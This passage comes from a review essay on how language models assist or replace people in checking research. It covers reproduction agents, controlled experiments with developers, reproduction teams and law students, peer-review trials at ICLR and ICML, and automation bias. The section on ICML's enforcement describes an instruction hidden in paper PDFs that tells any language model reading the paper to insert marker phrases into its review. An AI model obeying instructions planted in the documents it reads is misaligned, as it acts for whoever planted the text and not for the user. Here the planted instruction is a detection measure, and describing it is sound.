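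Other refutations were themselves wrong. Dong and colleagues describe a case where the organizers withdrew a charge against a paper after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. The agent's code had run and the two numbers did differ, so the output would not have revealed the mistake unless someone checked what the numbers measured.

For 242 papers, independent attempts gave conflicting results. An unofficial analysis in a reply to a forum post by ProCreations, who was provisionally second on the leaderboard, counted 405 claims that the same judge, the model GLM-5.2, marked as verified in one logbook and false in another. One claim was a mathematical statement that included the case where a parameter equals 2/3. One participant tested exactly 2/3, found that the statement failed there, and received the verdict "falsified". Another tested smaller values,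 dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence, and received "verified". The judge graded each logbook on the evidence in it, so its verdicts reflect the quality of an attempt more than the truth of a claim. The 23% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many ICML papers contain errors.

### What a matching result leaves open

A matching rerun shows that the code yields the published numbers, which rules out a mistyped table, a best run printed as an average, and results from a lost version of the code. But the rerun uses the same code, so it doesn't reveal a mismatch between the code and the paper, such as the misplaced blur filter. In one of the STAI-X papers, the checklist called for assembling a table from saved results, and in three audits the agent did only that. An agent with a blank checklist also reproduced the table, but it read the code that had generated the data and found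 that the threshold in the code differed from the one in the paper.

Rewriting the program from the paper's description is a better test for this kind of mismatch. A new program written from the image-classifier paper would filter only the training pictures, as described, and its accuracy would be lower than the published figure. But the lower accuracy wouldn't identify the cause, because the paper may have left out a harmless detail or the agent may have misread the paper. Somebody would still have to compare the two programs line by line.

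Neither rerunning a study nor rebuilding it tests its design. If the researchers openly tuned one classifier more carefully than the other, both methods will repeat the unfair comparison and match the published result. Kubota and colleagues recall an economics paper from 2010 that linked high public debt to slow growth and influenced debates on austerity. A later replication found that the paper's main result depended on a spreadsheet error, the selective exclusion of available data and an unusual weighting of countries and years. Recalculating the same spreadsheet would have returned the published figure. The exclusions and the weighting were choices, and someone outside the study had to question whether they were justified.

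In the extreme case, a rerun can confirm results based on fabricated data, because a correct program will reproduce a table of invented measurements exactly. Tracing each number to its source helps, but only as far back as the records go.

Agents also seem to be worse at judging whether an analysis makes sense than at getting it to run. Kubota and colleagues cite an experiment with human, AI-assisted and AI-led reproduction teams. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at identifying coding and data errors, particularly when the code ran but was based on a mistaken idea of how to handle the data.

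## Experiments on people who check work with a model's help

A tool's score when tested alone does not show how well a person will do with it. Suppose a program has ten bugs, and a developer working alone would find three. A model finds four, including one of those three. If the developer searches as carefully as before and also accepts every correct critique, they will find six in total. If the developer only works through the model's list, they will find at most four. If the model had found only two bugs, a developer who only worked through its list would find at most two, fewer than with no help.

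As in tests of models alone, the work being checked has to contain known errors, but researchers also have to choose at random who gets the model's help. If people choose for themselves, those who use a model may already be better or worse checkers than those who don't. Researchers should also count errors by severity, because reporting five untidy variable names doesn't make up for missing a bug that reverses the result. They should count wrong objections to sound work as well.

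### An early success with summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early positive result in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticize short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story, encyclopedia article or web page. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king named Steve, and the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The useful critique is that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft.

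People hired to evaluate summaries found about 50% more flaws when they could see a model's critiques. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, so the researchers knew which flaw the evaluators should find. Evaluators with critiques found that flaw 50% more often than those without.

Most of the flaws that the assisted evaluators reported came directly from the model. They took about as many from it as unassisted evaluators found in total. If an unassisted person found ten flaws, an assisted one would report about fifteen, ten from the model and five of their own. This doesn't prove that assisted people searched less, because the model would have listed some of the flaws they were going to notice anyway.

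The experiment predates ChatGPT, and its task was much easier than checking a study. Most of the passages were short, and anyone who could read one could judge whether a critique of its summary was right. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognize a flawed answer but not explain the flaw, in which case their critiques would not help a person find it. OpenAI later applied model-written critiques to code with CriticGPT.

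### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience, all but one of them working professionals. The developers reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. The study compared three conditions.

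- In the first, developers had no model review.
- In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which used GPT-4. The prompt simply asked for a detailed review of the program.
- In the third, they started from a review that correctly described every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatic.

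Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own. Each was asked to review three programs, one in each condition, though only 18 completed all three. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition, and over 50 hours of recorded work.

| | No model review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
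| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the developer's final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported about four more issues than those who started without one, but they did not find more of the planted issues. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added few of the rest. ChatGPT missed, for example, a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

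Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2. Among the other issues, those found by unaided developers averaged 1.8 and those raised by ChatGPT averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's low-rated comments suggested adding explanatory notes to code that was already clear. Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more low-severity issues without helping them find more high-severity ones. By "high-severity" they mean the planted issues as a group, but only 14 of those 48 were faults in what the program did. The rest were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

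The developers also tended to comment where the supplied review did. Those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for unaided developers. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, but unaided developers varied more in where they commented. A project that relies on several reviewers would lose some of that variety if they all started from the same model review.

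Neither kind of supplied review saved time. Developers took longer on average when they had one, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Even developers with a complete and correct review spent time working out what each comment meant and whether it was true. Developers' confidence did not differ significantly between the conditions either.

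Current models would probably find more of the planted issues than GPT-4 did. Developers given the complete review accepted nearly all of it and so found nearly every issue, which gives some idea of what a much better tool could do. But that review contained no false critiques, so the result doesn't show whether developers would have noticed any. Tufano and colleagues recommend inspecting the code first and reading the model's review afterwards, but they did not test this order.

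### Reproduction teams with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) described a large experiment on checking published analyses in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. The final version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026.

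In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 288 people, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams could not read the paper, code or data themselves and had to work through ChatGPT. Teams with ChatGPT had access to GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

Each team received an article from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology, with its code and data. Over seven hours, the team had to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose and run two further analyses to test whether the findings held up. The organizers had chosen papers that they knew contained coding errors, such as incorrectly merged datasets. They classified an error as major if it could in principle affect the paper's claims.

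| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them (mean) | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good further analyses | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-led teams did worst, with a 37% reproduction rate, but that figure is now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT's built-in programming environment ran Python, while the papers used Stata or R. In tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, later agents that run the original code directly did far better.

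The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is more relevant to people who use a model as an aid. The two kinds of team reproduced results at about the same rate and speed, and did not differ significantly in how many minor errors they found. But AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams. Adjusted for differences such as the teams' skills and software, the gap was about one major error per team, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

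There are reasons to be cautious about that gap. The number of major errors found varied widely from team to team, and human-only teams using Stata found significantly more than all the other groups. Each event used one paper for Stata users and another for R users, so the advantage may have depended on the particular papers. The share of known errors that a team missed did not differ significantly between human-only and AI-assisted teams. Teams missed 85% of the known errors on average, which shows that the task was hard for everyone.

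The experiment doesn't show why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have relied too heavily on ChatGPT, but among the assisted teams, those that used it more found more errors, though the difference wasn't significant. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people with strong coding skills may have worked harder in human-only teams, where nobody could leave the work to a chatbot. Every participant was offered co-authorship regardless of performance, so there was no direct reward for finding errors.

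The researchers later held group discussions with 25 participants. Those from AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, although the recorded times show no such advantage. They said they gave it small jobs, such as locating files and writing routine code, and made the main decisions themselves. Members of AI-led teams described long attempts to fix ChatGPT's mistakes and said they grew tired of writing prompts.

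### Law students checking default judgments

An experiment in law had a more encouraging result. When a creditor sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check first that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build an assistant for these checks, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

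The assistant divides each case into seven requirements. One requires the creditor to state the date of the last payment, give evidence for it, and have sued within four years of that date. For each requirement, the assistant does the following.

1. It searches the case file, which averages about 55 pages, for relevant pages.
2. It extracts the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. It looks for each extract in the original documents and discards any that it cannot find there.
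4. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that links to the passages.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. All received 80 minutes of training and the same checklist, and had up to ten minutes per case. Three trained research assistants had examined each case independently, and their majority answer counted as correct.

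Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time. The time saved was statistically significant for five of the seven requirements, where it ranged from 24% to 34%. Students with the assistant also made 47% to 62% fewer mistakes on three requirements that involved searching several pages for a fact. Their confidence did not rise significantly.

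Much of the improvement came from fewer wrong objections. The table sorts defects into those that should have prevented a judgment, those that should have reduced the award, and those the creditor could have corrected in an amended filing.

| Consequence of the defect | Defective cases | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant | Sound cases wrongly rejected, without | Sound cases wrongly rejected, with |
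|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 18% | 9% |
| Smaller award | 18 | 11 | 17 | 7% | 9% |
| Amended filing | 44 | 38 | 39 | 31% | 18% |

The assistant led students to catch one more of the most serious defects. The largest gain was in cases where the creditor had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed. Students may have missed some defects because of the time limit, since any requirement they had not answered after ten minutes counted as satisfied.

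The students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they accepted some on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues found that these losses were smaller than the gains from the assistant's correct advice.

### Narrow questions and open-ended searches

The law students had to answer the same fixed questions with or without the assistant, so even if it missed a defect, they still had to decide whether the requirement was met. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment had no such list, so ChatGPT's comments affected where they looked as well as what they concluded. This may be the most important difference between the two experiments, though neither tested it directly.

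The assistant's advice was also easier to check. A student could compare the date in the highlighted passage with the recommendation, whereas a developer who reads that a function is badly structured has to understand the function before deciding whether to agree. The time savings in the legal study fit this explanation. They were largest when students had to search many pages for a fact, and smaller and not statistically significant when students had to trace who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning.

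Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without its citations, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the citations contributed. They cite a related experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 law students. Highlighting passages in legal complaints reduced the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Directing people to the relevant text therefore seems to help more than giving them a shorter version to read.

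The aids also differed in quality. On its own, the legal assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, while unaided developers found a median of 50%. The law students were also new to debt cases, and experienced court staff might have gained less.

Some parts of checking an experiment resemble the legal task. In the image classifier example, a model could quote the five accuracies in the logs beside the average in the paper, and a person could verify the mismatch in a minute. It is harder to settle whether the team tuned both classifiers with equal effort, because the evidence may be scattered or missing, leaving no passage to highlight.

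### How many errors it takes to tell

In the developer and legal experiments, people with an aid performed about as well as the aid itself. Developers found about half of the planted issues with ChatGPT's review and nearly all of them with the complete review. The law students' accuracy with the assistant was within three percentage points of the assistant's own on every requirement. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews showed a similar pattern. If this pattern holds for newer models, people who use them should find more errors than these participants did, but all four experiments used GPT-4.1 or older models.

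The experiments are too small to rule out sizeable effects in either direction. Tufano and colleagues estimated that developers had almost the same odds of finding a planted issue with ChatGPT's review as without it. But the standard error they report gives a 95% confidence interval from about half the odds to about double. If unaided developers find 50% of the issues, developers with ChatGPT's help might find anywhere from 33% to 66%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because results for different issues in the same developer's review are not independent.

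Brodeur and colleagues had many more participants but used only 12 papers. Their results would be more convincing if the same gap in major errors appeared with a different set of papers, especially since the gap was largest among Stata users.

The legal study included too few serious defects to show whether the assistant helped students catch them. Students caught eight of 11 without the assistant and nine of 11 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. If the true rates were 73% and 82%, a study would need more than 300 seriously defective cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

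## Randomized trials of model assistance at machine-learning conferences

Large machine-learning conferences collect tens of thousands of reviews within a few weeks, so they can run far larger experiments than those with developers and law students. In its 2025 review round, ICLR sent a model's feedback to randomly chosen reviewers. In 2026, ICML allowed randomly chosen reviewers to use models. With random assignment, these experiments can measure the effects of the feedback and the permission, whereas Biswas and colleagues' survey at AAAI recorded people's opinions of model reviews.

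### Feedback on draft reviews at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested a program that criticizes the review instead of the paper. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the program read it alongside the paper and looked for three kinds of problem:

- vague criticism, such as asking for "more detail" about an experiment without naming the missing details
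- questions and complaints that the paper already answers
- unprofessional remarks

Reviewers received the suggestions privately and could ignore them. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama models. After the program pointed to a table of Llama 2 results, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The researchers did not design the program to suggest new criticisms of the paper.

The program used five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Two copies drafted suggestions separately, a third merged the lists, a fourth removed anything inaccurate, unclear or petty, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automatic tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer rather than the authors, did more than repeat the reviewer's words, and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the program started again, and after a second failure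 it sent nothing. The tests mostly checked the form of the feedback, so the program relied on the fourth copy to remove wrong suggestions.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. They selected 22,467 reviews for feedback this way and left 22,364 as controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The program rated 2,692 of the others as good enough already, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

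Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Those who revised adopted 12,222 suggestions, about two thirds of the ones they had received, according to a model's count. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so the result may not hold for lighter revisions.

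Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words, but the feedback did not cause all of that growth. Reviewers who chose to revise may have been more diligent, and some would have added text anyway. Comparing all reviews selected for feedback with all the controls avoids this problem. On average, the selected reviews grew by 21 words and the controls by seven, a difference of 14. If the feedback affected only the reviews that actually received it, it added an average of about 17 words to each.

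The effects on later stages were also small. Authors' replies to the selected reviews averaged 855 words, compared with 807 for the controls, and reviewers' answers to those replies averaged 116 words, compared with 110. Both differences were statistically significant. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, but this difference was not significant.

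The trial measured the quality of reviews, not how many errors reviewers found in papers. A reviewer who wrongly objected to a proof could follow the program's advice by making the same objection in more detail. The program could have prompted reviewers to withdraw some false criticisms, but it rarely commented on misunderstandings, because it could flag one only if the mistake was certain and it quoted the passage that proved it.

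### Two policies at ICML 2026

Kim and colleagues worked with ICML's organizers to compare the conservative policy, which banned language models, with the permissive one. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could upload a paper to a service that met privacy conditions, ask for explanations, look for related work and polish their finished reviews. ICML did not let them ask a model for a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft review. So neither policy allowed reviewers to ask a model what was wrong with a paper.

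Authors and reviewers first stated which policy they wanted. For 29% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. Half of the reviewers were willing to work under either policy. The experiment made two random comparisons within these preferences.

- For papers, ICML took the 16,877 whose authors had allowed the permissive policy and moved 1,686 of them to the ban. Everyone who reviewed these papers had to work without a model. The other 15,191 could have reviewers working under either policy.
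- For reviewers, ICML took people who had accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed models. It put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues then compared their reviews on the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group.

Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, rated the quality of the reviews. The last column below compares reviews of the same paper, and a positive number means the value was higher under the permissive policy.

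| | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Difference between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Rated quality (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

Reviews were about 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy in both comparisons. Scores, confidence and acceptance barely changed. In the comparison of reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's effect on scores runs from −0.07 to 0.07, which rules out a large effect.

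Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy in the comparison of papers, but not in the comparison of reviewers. Adjusting for length halved the difference in the paper comparison, from 0.08 to 0.04. Length alone can make a review look better. Slides from NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) describe an experiment in which researchers padded reviews by copying in the paper's abstract and repeating the reviewer's ratings. Evaluators rated the padded versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

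These results show the effect of changing a conference's rule, not the effect of using a model. In the survey after the review process, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model, but so did 22.5% of those under the ban. The reviews themselves differed less, with Pangram's detector classing 48.2% of those by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. If using a model affects reviews, this overlap between the groups would make the effect look smaller.

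### What reviewers said about using models

The survey drew 1,486 responses, a small fraction of those eligible. Reviewers who had won ICML's top award made up 41% of those who answered the question about awards, but 25% of all reviewers. The organizers also excluded people they had caught breaking the ban.

Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use. The forbidden uses were brainstorming criticisms or questions with a model (24.2%), having it draft an outline or part of the review (16.2%), and asking it for the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not explicitly address. Reviewers who thought their use might have been inappropriate often blamed their workload or unclear rules.

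Among reviewers who had used a model, 76.3% said it saved them time, 76.2% said it improved their reviews and 57.2% said it made them more confident. The trial found no rise in confidence and at most a slight rise in rated quality. Reviewers may overestimate the benefits, or the people who gain most from a model may have used one regardless of the policy. Most model users (83.7%) said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully, but the survey did not test this.

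Reviewers who had avoided models most often cited the rules (61.7%). About a fifth doubted that the models could do the work, and a similar share wanted to keep their judgment independent. Of all respondents, 53.9% thought ICML should try clearly labelled model reviews alongside human ones, as AAAI had done, and 29.9% opposed this.

### How ICML caught people who broke the ban

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML enforced the ban. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model that read it to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. When both phrases appeared in a review, a person checked that the reviewer was not pointing out the hidden instruction. The organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000.

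ICML found 795 such reviews by 506 people and deleted them. Fifty-one of these people had more than half of their reviews flagged, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Of the 506 people, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own, and ICML rejected 497 papers connected with them.

The test flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the share of people who admitted in the survey to using a model. It mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer into their review. It can miss even them, because a model may ignore the hidden instruction, although most models the organizers tested followed it more than 80% of the time. The test also flagged 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, but ICML took no action on those.

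### Do AI-assisted reviews raise scores?

An earlier study of ICLR 2024 suggests that AI assistance does affect scores. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used the detector GPTZero to estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. These reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19).

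To estimate the effect on acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a paper on a similar topic with only human reviews. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 might be paired with one whose three human reviewers gave 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

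Matching makes the papers comparable but not the reviewers, because ICLR's reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI. If lenient or hurried reviewers were more likely to use it, they would have given higher scores even without AI, and acceptance rates would still differ between the matched papers. Random assignment would spread such reviewers evenly between the groups. GPTZero also cannot show whether a reviewer used a model to form the judgment or only to polish the wording.

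The ICML trial does not refute the 0.14-point estimate, because the policy changed too few reviews. Pangram classed 58.8% of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy, a difference of about one review in five. If AI assistance added 0.14 points to each of those reviews, a paper's average score would rise by about 0.03, which is within the trial's margin of error of about 0.04. ICML's narrower six-point scale would probably make the rise even smaller.

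### A trial that would count errors

None of these studies shows whether reviewers find more errors in papers with a model's help. An experiment designed by NeurIPS for its 2026 conference comes closer, because it gives reviewers a model to consult. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, to use a model freely or to use one with structured guidance. Area chairs who don't know which condition applied then assess the reviews. But the announced plan does not include planted errors, so if the reviewer, the model and the area chair all miss a mistake, nobody will count it.

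In an experiment at a real conference, the computer scientist Nihar Shah worked with the organizers to submit three versions of a paper written for the purpose, each with one major error in a central claim. One of the 79 reviews identified the inserted error. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025), 54 reviewers did not comment on the faulty part and 19 considered it sound. Shah reported in his slides for the NeurIPS event that GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when prompted toward it, and never found the third.

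Medical journals have tested larger groups of reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one trial in which 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and another in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. A conference could also plant errors in papers and give a randomly chosen group of reviewers access to a model's review.

1. Authors volunteer their submissions, and the organizers send copies to extra reviewers whose scores do not affect the decision. These reviewers agree beforehand that some papers may have been altered.
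2. Specialists plant errors of known severity in some copies and leave others clean. Zubeldia and colleagues used a similar arrangement to test models, with only a few errors per copy to keep the papers realistic.
3. A model reviews every copy once. The organizers save these reviews and record which planted errors each one names.
4. The organizers randomly decide which reviewers see the model's review. Those who don't see it get the same amount of time.
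5. Judges who do not know who had the model's review count the planted errors that each person reports, by severity, and the wrong objections to clean copies.

The organizers should separately count the errors that the model missed. If reviewers who saw the model's review find fewer of these errors than reviewers who worked alone, they have searched less for themselves, even if they find more errors in total.

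The order of work could also matter, so a third group might see the model's review only after submitting their own. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a small pilot of this kind. Fifty students from one laboratory will each complete a review that they cannot change afterwards, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time.

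A large conference has more than enough reviewers for the full trial. Suppose each altered copy has one planted error and people working alone find 30% of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, each group would need about 360 reviews of altered copies. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% among errors the model missed, each group would need about 290 reviews of papers with such errors. If the model misses 40% of the planted errors, each group would need about 730 reviews in total, or about 1,460 for two groups. ICML's main track had 90,822 reviews in 2026.

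The planted errors would need testing beforehand, because if they were as hard to find as Shah's, both groups might find almost none. Reviewers who know that some papers contain planted errors will probably read more carefully than usual, so the trial could understate how much less they search for errors in ordinary work when they have a model's review.

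## How a model's review can lower a person's vigilance, and what counters it

Automation bias leads reviewers to make errors of commission, such as repeating a model's false criticism of a proof, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a fault because the model did not mention it. Someone checking the image classifier might work through the model's long list of comments on the statistics, never open the script, and so never see the misplaced blur filter.

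Complacency, a related effect, occurs when people monitor less closely because an automatic system does part of the work. Researchers usually treated complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a joint explanation based on attention. Complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once, and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A conference reviewer is in this position, with several qualities to judge and often several papers to finish by the same deadline. If a model seems to have dealt with correctness, the reviewer may be tempted to spend the time on the other qualities.

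People are more tempted to rely on an aid that is usually right. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance, when the aid gives either wrong advice or none, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Human reviewers will meet this situation more often as models improve. If 95% of a model's critiques are correct, a person has to check an average of 20 to find a false one. Searching for errors that the model missed also becomes less rewarding, because fewer remain.

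### When a model's review helps

Suppose that a person working alone finds a share h of the errors in a paper, and a model finds a share r. With the model's review in hand, the person accepts its correct flags with probability a and finds a share h′ of the errors it missed. Together they find

r × a + (1 − r) × h′.

The review helps if this is more than h, which requires h′ to be greater than (h − ra) / (1 − r).

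If h is 40%, r is 30% and a is 90%, a person who searches as thoroughly as before will find 40% of the errors that the model missed. Together they find 27% + 28% = 55% of all errors. If h′ falls below about 19%, the pair finds fewer errors than the person would alone. The person's search can therefore lose just over half its effectiveness before the review does harm. The 29 developers who found no more planted issues with ChatGPT's review than without it may have been close to this break-even point.

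But the calculation assumes that the person finds the errors the model missed as often as the rest. In practice, some errors are hard for both the person and the model to find. The next table uses the same averages, but half the errors are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Model alone | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Pair, if the person searches as before | 82% | 10% | 46% |

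The pair now finds only 46% of the errors, because most of those the model finds are easy and the person would have found many of them anyway. The errors the model misses are mainly hard, and even a person whose vigilance hasn't dropped finds only 27% of them. The break-even point is still 19%, so the gain disappears once the person's search becomes about a third less effective.

A team that knows only the two averages cannot tell which of these cases it is in. It also needs to know how often its reviewers catch the errors that the model misses. The formula leaves out errors of commission, so a pair that finds more real errors may still raise more false objections.

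### Accuracy where the model is wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured something close to h′. They collected 3,957 questions of the kind people answer when supervising AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model's statement is true. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, an online panel, and used the most common answer among three people. None of the questions involved reviewing a research paper.

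The study tested two forms of help. In the first, people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason, but did not see how confident the model was. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| | Three answers from Sonnet | Question split by Gemini |
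|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on all questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but where the model was wrong, people with its help gave the right answer about 40% less often than people without it. This drop is larger than the one-third drop that cancels the gain in the example with easy and hard errors, although answering a question differs from searching a paper. The closest match to missing a fault was failing to recognize a dangerous plan for an AI agent. Unaided people recognized 89.7% of these plans, compared with 81.2% for people who saw Sonnet's answers and 84.9% for those who had Gemini's help.

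Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and do not claim that the help caused the differences. They also judged whether a model was wrong from a separate set of its answers, so the advice people saw sometimes differed from the answer that was judged.

Both forms of help were meant to keep people thinking for themselves. When the model's top answer was wrong and another of the three it offered was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test about lying models and 16% in a test about values, although the list was supposed to help them notice such errors. On questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

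Even a fully alert person can add only a limited amount to a model's accuracy. People working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. In an earlier study of a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the equivalent figure was 8.9%, and combining human and AI judgments raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone.

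### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to protect independent judgment is to make people think about a problem before they see the machine's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. For example, a program may require the user to enter a decision first or to wait for the advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested such designs with pictures of meals. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the time. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online, who each answered questions under two randomly chosen conditions. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

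| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost with an ordinary suggestion, but they still did much worse than people without any AI. Forcing did not reduce accuracy overall. The figures combine several forcing designs that did not differ significantly, so they don't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

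The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved accuracy on the complete task, including the replacement, only among people who said they enjoy demanding thought. Others improved at identifying the ingredient but not significantly at the whole task.

A first decision takes far longer for a paper or program than for a meal, because the reviewer would have to read the whole work before opening the model's report. The reviewer would then have a list of problems that the model had not influenced, which would at least protect against errors of omission. Tufano and colleagues recommended this order for code review but did not test it, and the meal experiment is weak evidence that it would work there.

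### Evidence without a verdict

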